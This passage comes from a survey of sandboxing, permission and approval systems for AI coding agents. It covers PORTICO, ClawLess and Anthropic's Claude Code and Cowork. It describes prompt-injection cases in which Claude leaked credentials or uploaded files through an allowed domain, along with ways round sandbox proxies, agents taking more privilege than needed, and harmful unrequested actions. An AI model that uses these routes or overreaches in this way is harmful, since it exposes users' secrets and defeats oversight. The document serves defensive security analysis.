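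The main tests on the first three suites ran each task five times with the model Qwen3-Coder 30B. They compared PORTICO against full access, a fixed list of allowed tools, a general sandbox, and a version of PORTICO that never grants permissions beyond the starting set.

| Result | Full access | Fixed list | Sandbox | PORTICO, no grants | PORTICO with grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A: runs with a forbidden action | 100% | 82% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
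| Suite B: runs completed | 97% | 97% | 97% | 21% | 87% |
| Suite C: runs with a forbidden action | 31% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Suite C: runs completed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |

The zeros are weak evidence because PORTICO and the scorer used the same contract to determine what was forbidden, so any working monitor should score zero. The completion figures are more informative. In Suite B, temporary grants recovered most of the work that the starting permissions blocked, but PORTICO still finished only 161 of 185 runs, while the fixed list and the sandbox each finished 180. Some grants were too narrow, and sometimes the model had no way to request what it needed.

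To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro built a version of PORTICO that started with the same access and issued the same grants at the same moments, but never withdrew them. Both versions behaved alike until closure. PORTICO then refused all 10 attempts to read a file again, while the other version allowed all 10. In six further cases, the model received a planted instruction to use expired access to write a file, alter Git data or send something over the network. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, while the other version carried them out.

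These results confirm that revocation works as designed. The benefit to a developer depends on how often a coding agent would misuse old access in normal work, which remains unknown. Santos-Grueiro does not present the results as an estimate of that frequency.

Another comparison tested whether hiding unavailable actions from the model helps. Both designs enforced the same rules, but one showed the model a much broader set of actions to propose than PORTICO did. Over 20 runs, the model made 84 forbidden proposals with the broader set and 67 with PORTICO's. In a separate group of eight tasks, it made 39 with the broader set and 48 with PORTICO's. Neither design carried out a forbidden action in either group, so the case for hiding options is weak.

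### ClawLess and the scope hierarchy

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, start from the assumption that an agent will eventually turn malicious. They define three levels of trust, called scopes. The monitor, which enforces the rules, is the most trusted, followed by the agent and then a sandbox for scripts that the agent downloads. For every file, process or connection *e*, the permissions must satisfy

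P(*e*, Sandbox) ⊆ P(*e*, Agent) ⊆ P(*e*, Monitor)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. A sandbox can therefore never hold a permission that the agent above it lacks. A configuration that lets a downloaded script write to a folder the agent can only read breaks this rule. Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, can detect the error before the agent runs.

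Running code needs special treatment because ClawLess is designed to run downloaded scripts in the sandbox, not in the agent's own environment. Lu and colleagues therefore define a permission called *NoExecute*, which marks a file that a scope must not run. The agent has this marker and the sandbox may lack it, so the sandbox can run the script without breaking the hierarchy.

The same principle appears in systems where agents delegate work to each other. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that use cryptography to prevent an agent from passing on more permission than it received.

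ClawLess can also change its rules based on what the agent has done. After the agent reads a sensitive file, a rule can block it from sending data over the network. Such a rule would stop the agent from sending out the password that remains in the conversation after PORTICO withdraws a handle. However, the agent may then be unable to finish a task that involves both a secret and an outside service. For some of these cases, Lu and colleagues let the agent refer to a credential without seeing its contents.

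ClawLess translates its policies into rules for system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. The formal check covers the policy, but the protection also depends on that translation and on the software that enforces the rules. Lu and colleagues assume that this software has no vulnerabilities, though they acknowledge that no such software exists in practice. They report no measurements of attacks stopped, tasks completed or speed.

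### From prepared tasks to ordinary repositories

Suite D is the closest of these tests to ordinary coding work. All six designs in its main test, including full access, completed all 14 contracts without a forbidden action. The results indicate that PORTICO can operate on real project layouts, but they provide little evidence about safety because there was no harm to prevent.

In additional runs on real repositories with other models, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of contract and model, while a version that kept its grants until the end completed all 42. Some contracts withdrew access too early or offered no way to renew it, and some models did not ask for a new grant. Developers would probably meet these problems more often in their own repositories, where nobody has prepared the contract around a known solution.

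Someone also has to write the contracts. Santos-Grueiro found that eight templates covered the 70 tasks in the test collection, but did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same contract for the same task. When he deliberately put the wrong file in a contract, PORTICO allowed access to that file.

Noyan's results apply even less directly to repository work. The fictional company has an engineering department, but its permissions are as broad as "read GitHub" and "execute code". A useful classifier for coding agents would have to predict specific files and network destinations, which differ between repositories.

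*CAPMAS* (2026) reports better accuracy. Its model retrieved the right set of permissions for about 91% of requests while selecting no more than 10 of 3,176 tools. But these requests were also synthetic, and the model had seen descriptions of the available tools during training. Real requests are often vaguer. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes FORTIS, a study in which ten leading models chose more privilege than necessary, especially when requests were incomplete or emphasized convenience. In FORTIS, the agents chose their own privileges. A separate classifier might do better, but it would have to interpret the same vague requests.

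A more reliable way to find out whether a coding task needs a permission is to run the task without it. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to detect malicious instruction files in repositories. The system runs the task with all the permissions that a file requests, then repeats it with one removed. If the result passes the same tests both times, the task did not need that permission. The method flagged all 314 malicious files and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file. It could also produce better training labels for a permission classifier, if the tests cover everything the developer wants.

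### Use in products

None of the three main systems comes with a report of its use in a shipped product. Noyan has released the trained classifier and its data. Santos-Grueiro has released PORTICO as an MCP server and checked that Codex and Claude Code can connect to it, but these checks covered the interface, not the agents' performance. A developer who connected PORTICO to either agent would have to make sure the agent's other tools could not reach the same files.

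Noyan notes that companies already use tools that issue short-lived credentials after a person or an automated workflow approves a request, but these tools do not work out the permissions from the task. OAuth, a common standard for giving one program access to another service, does not tie permissions to a task either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that an OAuth permission to read files does not specify which documents the task concerns or expire when the task is finished. A short-lived credential can limit how long the agent has access, but someone still has to turn a request such as "triage these tickets" into a precise list of what the agent may do.

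## Anthropic's sandboxes for Claude

With PORTICO, somebody has to write a contract for each task. Anthropic avoids that work by setting one kind of boundary for each product, chosen to suit its users. In May 2026, Anthropic described three such designs, for its chat site claude.ai, for Claude Code and for Cowork, an agent for general office work.

On claude.ai, Claude can write and run code, for example to draw a chart. The code runs in a gVisor container, an isolated environment whose files last for one session. Because the container is on Anthropic's servers rather than the user's computer, Anthropic's main concern was to protect its own systems and keep customers' sessions apart. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot reach files on the user's disk.

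Claude Code has to run on the developer's machine because it needs the project and the tools installed there. Anthropic assumed that developers could read a shell command and judge its risk, so at launch Claude Code could read files freely but asked before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks, and Anthropic added a sandbox that uses operating system features (Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux). Sandboxed commands can write to the workspace without approval but have no network access until someone allows a destination. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox cut approval prompts by 84% in internal use.

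Most Cowork users are not programmers. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* reports that more than 90% of Cowork's use is outside software development. People who can't read a shell command can't sensibly decide whether to make an exception for it. Anthropic wanted a boundary that never asks users to make that decision, so it ran Cowork in a virtual machine on the user's desktop.

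### What separates a command from the computer

Programs rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, connect to the network and start other programs. Anthropic's sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host computer's kernel the agent's code can reach.

Seatbelt attaches rules to a process, and the macOS kernel checks the process's requests against them. Bubblewrap uses Linux namespaces, which give a process its own view of the disk, the network and other running programs. In Claude Code's sandbox, the network view has no outside connection, so traffic can leave only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. Linux users can add a seccomp filter, which blocks chosen system calls and which Claude Code uses to block Unix sockets. Landlock, another Linux feature, lets a program restrict its own access to files without building a separate view of the disk.

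A command sandboxed with Seatbelt or bubblewrap still runs on the host's kernel. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that a flaw in that kernel could in theory let a command escape. Ordinary Docker containers have the same weakness.

gVisor puts another program between the container and the host's kernel. This program intercepts system calls and handles most of them itself, so hostile code would have to break gVisor before attacking the host's kernel, and even then would have only limited access to it. A virtual machine goes further by running a complete second kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, keeps this guest kernel apart from the host. The hypervisor and the code that imitates disks and network cards can also have flaws, and Anthropic cautions that a virtual machine is not automatically safer than gVisor.

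| Mechanism | What stands between the command and the host | What the host still shares | Cost in speed | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | Rules checked by the macOS kernel | Kernel, most files for reading | Very low | Nothing to install |
| Bubblewrap | Separate views of disk, network and processes | Kernel, most files for reading | Very low | Two packages, plus a system setting on recent versions of Ubuntu |
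| Docker container | Separate views of disk, network and processes | Kernel, any folders the user connects | Low | A container image, folders and network rules |
| gVisor | A program that handles most system calls | Limited access to the kernel | Medium to high | An extra component for Docker |
| Virtual machine | A second kernel and a hypervisor | Hypervisor, any folders the user connects | High | Medium to high effort |

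How much gVisor slows a program depends heavily on what the program does. By Anthropic's figures, pure computation runs at almost full speed, simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Installing the web shop's time-zone package would probably slow down more than calculating the delivery dates, because package installers handle many small files. Virtual machines have become lighter, at least on servers. Firecracker, which strips out most of the imitated hardware, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

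Claude Code's sandbox adds little overhead, but it is not always active. Anthropic leaves it off by default and does not offer it on native Windows. If the sandbox cannot start, for instance because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has set this to be a fatal error. Codex, by contrast, refuses to run a command whose file rules it cannot enforce.

The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do web fetches, local MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments). Blocking access to a folder of private keys in the sandbox settings stops shell commands from opening it, but blocking Claude's file-reading tool requires a separate permission rule. Anthropic therefore considers this sandbox insufficient by itself for unattended work. It recommends running the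 whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's standalone sandbox runtime, which applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to everything in the session.

### Cowork's virtual machine and the move to the cloud

In Cowork's first version, the entire agent ran inside the virtual machine. It could see only two folders on the computer, the one the user had selected and Cowork's own settings folder. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms in this machine. Two of them work from outside the guest kernel and would remain in place if the agent gained full control of the guest. No component had the authority to run a command outside the virtual machine, so neither a planted instruction nor a careless click could cause one to run there.

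Under this arrangement, Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude could not help diagnose the fault. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the host and kept only code execution inside the virtual machine. It judged that this had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network available to any code Claude runs.

That judgement covers only part of what Cowork does. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that in this version the host also handles file edits in connected folders, web fetches and local MCP servers. An application-level permission system, rather than the hypervisor, governs these actions. A mistake in that system could expose the host directly, whereas the outer boundary of the original virtual machine would still have stood between a mistake inside it and the host.

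Local virtual machines also cause support problems. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* includes fixes for two Windows faults, in which the virtual machine's background service is not running or its disk image cannot move between drives.

Anthropic began running Cowork sessions on its own servers in July 2026. TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* reported at the time that the cloud had become the default and that local sessions still worked. On 6 October, Anthropic removed the local option for new tasks on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans, according to its *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Tasks that had already started on a computer can finish there, and organizations' existing desktop deployments can still run tasks locally. For individual subscribers, Anthropic is therefore phasing out the desktop virtual machine it described in May.

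Each cloud session gets its own sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that code in the sandbox cannot reconfigure, and the sandbox cannot reach addresses on a company's private network. If Claude needs a local file, the desktop app fetches a copy, but only from folders the user has connected and only while the app is open.

Claude no longer runs code on the user's computer, but copies of the user's files now go to Anthropic's servers. Claude Code and local Cowork also send the model whatever text they read, which narrows the privacy difference. Anthropic tells people who want to keep new tasks on their own computer to use Claude Code in the desktop app. Claude Code's built-in sandbox isolates code less than a virtual machine does, and the user has to turn it on.

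### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Suppose the web shop's new package contains hostile code, and the sandbox restricts file access but not network access. The code cannot alter anything outside the project, but most of the disk is readable by default, so it can read the developer's private keys and send them anywhere.

If the sandbox limits the network but not files, the code cannot send the keys out immediately, but it can alter a file that later runs outside the sandbox, such as the build script in the Codex example. The network limit does not apply there, so the altered file could send the keys out. Leaving either files or the network unrestricted can therefore undo the limit on the other.

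Even in folders that commands may change, Anthropic protects some files, including Claude Code's settings, shell startup files and the scripts Git runs automatically. Allow rules cannot lift this protection. A user can remove it only by turning off file isolation altogether, which a downloaded project's settings cannot do.

The standalone runtime on Linux has a weaker version of this protection. It builds its list of protected files when it starts, so the list does not cover a repository that the agent downloads during the session. The macOS version checks each write as it happens. Anthropic advises Linux users to review whatever an unattended session created before trusting it.

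Claude Code's proxy checks each requested host against lists of allowed and denied domains. A program that ignores the proxy settings cannot connect, because it has no other route to the network. Ignoring those settings was enough to escape Wiesen's early Windows prototype.

The proxy does not inspect encrypted traffic by default, so it relies on the host name that a program supplies. Anthropic acknowledges that code could exploit this to reach a host outside the list. A company that needs a stronger limit can install its own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic. The company then has to manage that proxy's security certificates and filter the traffic itself, because Claude Code's domain lists no longer apply to traffic sent there.

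### Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

Credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, but an agent often needs to use the accounts that they unlock.

In the cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic keeps the real GitHub token outside the sandbox by placing a proxy between Git and GitHub, the service that hosts the repository. Inside the sandbox, Git holds a limited credential that identifies the session to the proxy. When Claude pushes a change, the proxy checks this credential and confirms that the push goes to the permitted branch. It then adds the real token and forwards the request. Hostile code in the sandbox could steal the limited credential but not the GitHub token.

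Hiding a token from the agent does not protect the account behind it. If a proxy added a powerful token to every request, the agent could delete a repository without seeing the token. This is why the check on the branch matters. In the web shop example, the proxy could let Claude push to its working branch but refuse a push to the main one.

Local users of Claude Code can get part of this protection through masking. Commands see a meaningless placeholder instead of the credential, and the proxy substitutes the real value when a request goes to an approved host. Anthropic attaches several conditions:

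- The user has to list each credential, because Claude Code has no built-in list of secrets to protect.
- The proxy has to decrypt traffic to make the substitution, and the setting for this is still experimental.
- On macOS, Claude Code blocks a masked file completely, so tools that sign in with that file stop working inside the sandbox.
- If the user asks Claude Code to mask only part of a file and the search pattern finds nothing, the default is to give a warning and leave the real file readable.

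Masking would not solve the web shop's problem with its database password, because most database software ignores the proxy. Even with the right password, the test could not connect to an outside database from inside the sandbox. On Linux, a sandboxed command can reach servers that it started itself, so the developer could have the test start a temporary database with a throwaway password and keep the shop's real password off the machine.

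### Where Anthropic's limits failed

Claude Code normally asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities to Anthropic, three of which involved code that ran before the user had answered. Claude Code read the project's settings during startup, and those settings could contain commands. Anthropic had in effect trusted these settings because they were stored locally, although the project might have come from a stranger. Claude Code now reads and runs nothing in the project's settings until the user accepts the folder.

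A second failure involved traffic to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork's egress control allowed because Cowork cannot work without it. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead Claude to upload other files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy approved the uploads because the service was on its list of allowed destinations.

Anthropic had assumed that if a destination was safe, every action there was safe too. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so an upload to somebody else's account now fails. The proxy is inside the machine because Anthropic's servers could not tell Cowork's requests from those of any other program. The company now treats allowing a domain as allowing everything a program can do there.

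Anthropic's staff exposed another weakness in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to collect cloud credentials and send them away. The employee ran it. In 25 repeats, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times, though a test of one prompt can't establish how often such attacks succeed. Checks based on the user's intent could not help because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack.

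Many companies use endpoint detection software to monitor programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. This software could detect that Cowork's virtual machine was running, but not what happened inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, though it concedes that this does not replace live monitoring. Since the move to the cloud, the software still can't monitor the work, because it now happens on Anthropic's computers.

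In Anthropic's experience, gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors held up, but the parts Anthropic wrote around them failed. Established components have been through years of attacks and repairs, so it makes sense for a company building its own agent to focus its security review on the new code that connects them. However, Anthropic's record covers only the flaws that someone found.

### Retrying a command outside the sandbox

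Some ordinary commands fail in Claude Code's sandbox. On macOS, for example, pushing the web shop's change over SSH, a common way to connect to a Git server, fails even when the developer has allowed the host. Claude can then ask to run the command outside the sandbox, where the command has the developer's full access to files and the network.

Anthropic's documentation from June 2026 described this retry as something that "requires your approval". The current rules depend on the session's permission mode, which determines when Claude Code asks before acting. In an ordinary terminal session they work as follows:

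| Permission mode | Who decides on the retry |
|---|---|
| Manual, or the mode that accepts file edits automatically | The user |
| Auto mode | A separate model |
| The mode that bypasses permissions | Nobody, and the command runs |
| The mode that never asks | Nobody, and Claude Code refuses the command |

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that, from version 2.1.283 onwards, auto mode is the default for terminal sessions and for the code editor VS Code. If a developer turns on the sandbox and changes no other settings, a model will therefore usually decide when a command may run outside the sandbox.

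Allow rules can also let a command run outside the sandbox without anyone noticing. If a developer has allowed a download tool to run without asking, the rule also approves the tool's retry outside the sandbox. A rule that makes Claude Code ask about every such retry prevents this because it takes precedence over the allow rule.

Strict sandbox mode stops Claude from retrying commands outside the sandbox. Users can turn it on, and administrators can impose it on a whole company. A command can then leave the sandbox only if it matches a list of exclusions. Anthropic warns against excluding scripts that Claude can edit, since Claude could change such a script and then run it with full access. Administrators cannot fully lock the list, because developers can add exclusions in their own settings.

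The network boundary has similar exceptions. The operating system enforces it, but in auto mode a model can approve extra hosts. Claude can attach a list of these hosts to a command, and the reviewing model evaluates the hosts and the command together. Approval opens those hosts for that command only. If an administrator locks the list of domains, Claude Code refuses any additions.

### Deterministic limits and their upkeep

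Simon Willison, a programmer who writes regularly about AI agent security, objected to this reliance on models when auto mode appeared. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) argued that AI-based defences against prompt injection are hard to trust because they are "non-deterministic by nature". The same model might block an action once and allow it the next time. He wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict file access and network connections.

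His example was auto mode's exception for packages that a project already lists. On the day he wrote, attackers had compromised a release of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models. A project that listed the library without specifying an exact version could have installed that release. Auto mode's exception would have allowed the installation, and so would a sandbox that allowed access to the package site. But the sandbox could have prevented the package's code from reading private keys or contacting a host outside the allowed list.

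Anthropic's test results support Willison's concern about repeated attempts. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. Repeating an identical attempt against a fixed rule does not improve the attacker's odds.

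Fixed rules can still contain mistakes, which recur every time the rules are applied. Cowork's egress control would have allowed every upload to the attacker's account, just as it allowed legitimate traffic. Users also need to know what the rules cover. Willison complained in May that makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly enough for him to judge how far to trust them, and he praised Anthropic's account as an exception.

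In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic argues against relying on sandboxes alone because they need constant configuration and their isolation breaks down when work requires the network or the host. According to its sandbox documentation, Docker and a file-watching program used by the JavaScript test tool Jest do not work inside the sandbox. On macOS, the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may fail when they check a server's security certificate. Anthropic's remedy for several of these problems is to run the tool outside the sandbox, so the sandbox covers less of the work in projects that depend heavily on such tools.

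Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one, and recommends containing the environment first and steering the model second. Claude Code's defaults do not follow that order, since auto mode is on and the sandbox is off. This spares new users the failed commands, but it leaves them without the protection that Willison wanted and that Anthropic found necessary after the February exercise.

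It is hard to tell from Anthropic's figures how much work the sandbox would disrupt if it were on by default. The 84% reduction is in approval prompts during the company's own use, and doesn't measure attacks stopped or tasks completed. Anthropic's May account doesn't give the rate at which its sandboxes blocked harmful actions or caused legitimate commands to fail. A developer can at least measure how many legitimate commands fail in one project by running its usual build and tests through Claude Code in strict mode.

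## Manual approval: what people catch

When a command needs more access than the sandbox allows, Codex and Claude Code can ask the developer to approve it. This protects developers only if they refuse the dangerous requests. In March 2026, Anthropic cited approval fatigue as a reason to doubt that they would. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a direct test of how often people notice a dangerous command among ordinary ones.

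### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the organizers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did not run it. Anthropic also tested auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, on the same commands.

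The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and missed the rest, while the reviewer blocked 937 (89%).

Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The figures of 137 and 110 in this table are calculated from those counts.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
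| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the reviewer or a person can stop a command, together they stop 943 commands, or 89.6%, against 89.0% for the reviewer alone. If the reviewer instead refers the commands it blocks to a person who can overrule it, and that person answers as these testers did, they stop only the 137 commands that both refused, slightly fewer than a person alone would stop. People might be stricter if they knew that a reviewer had already objected, but Anthropic's study did not test this.

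Testers and the reviewer also tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught, but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If the misses had been unrelated, testers would have refused about 16 of those 116 instead of 6. An inattentive person is therefore a weak second check, much like a second reviewer built on a similar model, because both tend to miss what the first reviewer misses.

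### Limits of the study

Anthropic paid for the study and used it to support a product decision. Its post gives totals, but not the commands or how many different ones the organizers used. If they reused a few dozen, the 1,053 sessions provide a lot of evidence about people but much less about the reviewer, which judged the same few dozen commands repeatedly. Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the commands through.

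A developer who might lose a week's work on a real project has more reason to read a prompt than the testers had, and knows which commands are unusual for that project. But the testers knew about the evaluation, which could have made them more careful, and the commands were meant to be obvious. The figure for developers at work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%. It is also unclear how many of the testers were developers, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in its chart caption, as Willison reproduces it.

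Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that everybody notices about one in seven dangerous commands, or that one tester in seven reads every prompt and the others read none. The difference matters to anyone who reads every prompt. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a regression for people who approve every action carefully. The August study measured the average tester, so it doesn't contradict that. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

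Anthropic also does not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, or how many the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions. The planted commands probably had little to do with the task, which makes them easier to catch for a reviewer that compares each action with the user's request. Overeager actions are harder for it to catch, and it missed a higher share of them in Anthropic's March test on real cases.

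### What the prompt shows

People can judge only what a prompt shows them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports that the second paper examined, 31 involved uninformative prompts and 80 involved users who had let the agent's actions run without approval.

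*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a better approval prompt helps. Eighty unpaid volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions, six harmless and six malicious, proposed by an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a person can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

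Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the display showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
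| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, but the benefit of organizing it is less certain. After adjustment, volunteers with the fourth display approved malicious requests 7.9 percentage points less often than those with the third, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and did not register it in advance.

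Even with the plainest display, the volunteers refused 45% of the malicious requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but half of the requests the volunteers saw were malicious, and judging requests was their only job. Developers rarely see a dangerous request, and when they do, they are in the middle of other work. Better displays also take time to read. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take a developer nearly half an hour.

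### Attention over a long session

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's block rate stayed level. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but it may not explain the whole drop. People who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they may have made up a larger share of the testers who reached 50. Choosing the moment of the swap at random would have reduced this problem, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the organizers did so.

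Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, and the 84% reduction that Anthropic attributes to its sandbox would turn 50 prompts into 8. But the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so people would still miss most of them without fatigue.

Evidence suggests a similar drift in code review, where people judge an agent's finished change instead of a single command. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the period, which suggests that the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

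However, the agents may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality to rule this out. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a behavioural sign of habituation in code review, but not the decline in reviewers' language that earlier research might predict.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues consider a likely underestimate. One interviewee complained that careful reading defeats the point of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

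About three quarters of respondents look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% look harder at unexpected ones. This is sensible when most prompts are harmless, but it only works if people can recognize a dangerous request at a glance. Most of Anthropic's testers approved commands that were meant to be easy to recognize as dangerous.

### Reading a 97% approval rate

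Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures, up from 93% in its March account. This rate could reflect careful review if nearly all prompts were harmless, although Anthropic takes it as a sign that many people approve by reflex. For example, if one prompt in 200 were dangerous, someone who refused exactly those prompts would still approve 99.5% of them all.

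A change in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people may disagree with an agent less often because they have become more acquiescent, not because the agent has improved. It suggests planting known errors in the agent's output and checking whether people catch them. Anthropic's controlled study used a version of this method, so its results are more informative than the approval rate.

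Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a whole task, compared with 3% of single requests. It has found that users tend to want to exercise judgement most over the overall strategy. But users can reject a plan that isn't dangerous. The web shop's developer might turn down a plan to install a time-zone package because Python already has tools for the job. The 39% rejection rate is evidence that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how often they would catch a harmful one.

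Approval counts also miss other forms of oversight. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. Intervening can keep a long task on course, but it cannot restore a database the agent has already deleted.

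### Approvals that outlast the prompt

Many users avoid prompts by writing allow rules. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands. It says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers these two kinds of rule essentially equivalent, because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with an allow rule for shell commands. Almost half of active users have rules this broad in the first case, and about a quarter in the second. Anthropic puts the growth at roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

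At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Developers get no permission prompts in those sessions, so they cannot refuse a command before it runs. The case for an automated reviewer is strongest in these sessions because it holds no matter how carefully people read prompts.

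One click can also remove many future prompts. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reply to a single prompt, such as "always allow", can change the stored rules. The reply then governs later actions, sometimes in later sessions, although the user has seen only the first one. A user tired after 50 other prompts may therefore grant a standing permission carelessly. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools avoid treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. Permissions that end with the task, like PORTICO's loans, would limit how long a careless click stays in effect.

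### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 is a fully reversible action in the workspace, 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company.

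Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag as well as on how much harm occurs. If each mode produced 24 serious cases, but the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in each mode or the number of sessions they came from.

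Users also choose their own mode, and those who follow Anthropic's advice do their highest-stakes production work under manual review, where any mistake is likely to be more severe. Some manual sessions may also include commands that a broad allow rule let through without a prompt, which would make those sessions poor evidence about human attention. The grading model could add another bias if it makes the same kinds of mistakes as the reviewing model, because it would then also classify as harmless the actions that auto mode wrongly allowed.

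The flagged sessions show a difference in the same direction as the controlled study, but the size of that difference is weak evidence of how much a developer would gain by switching. Anthropic would have to randomly assign similar users to the two modes to measure that gain.

### Rules written in advance

If people judge poorly during a session, they might do better by deciding beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

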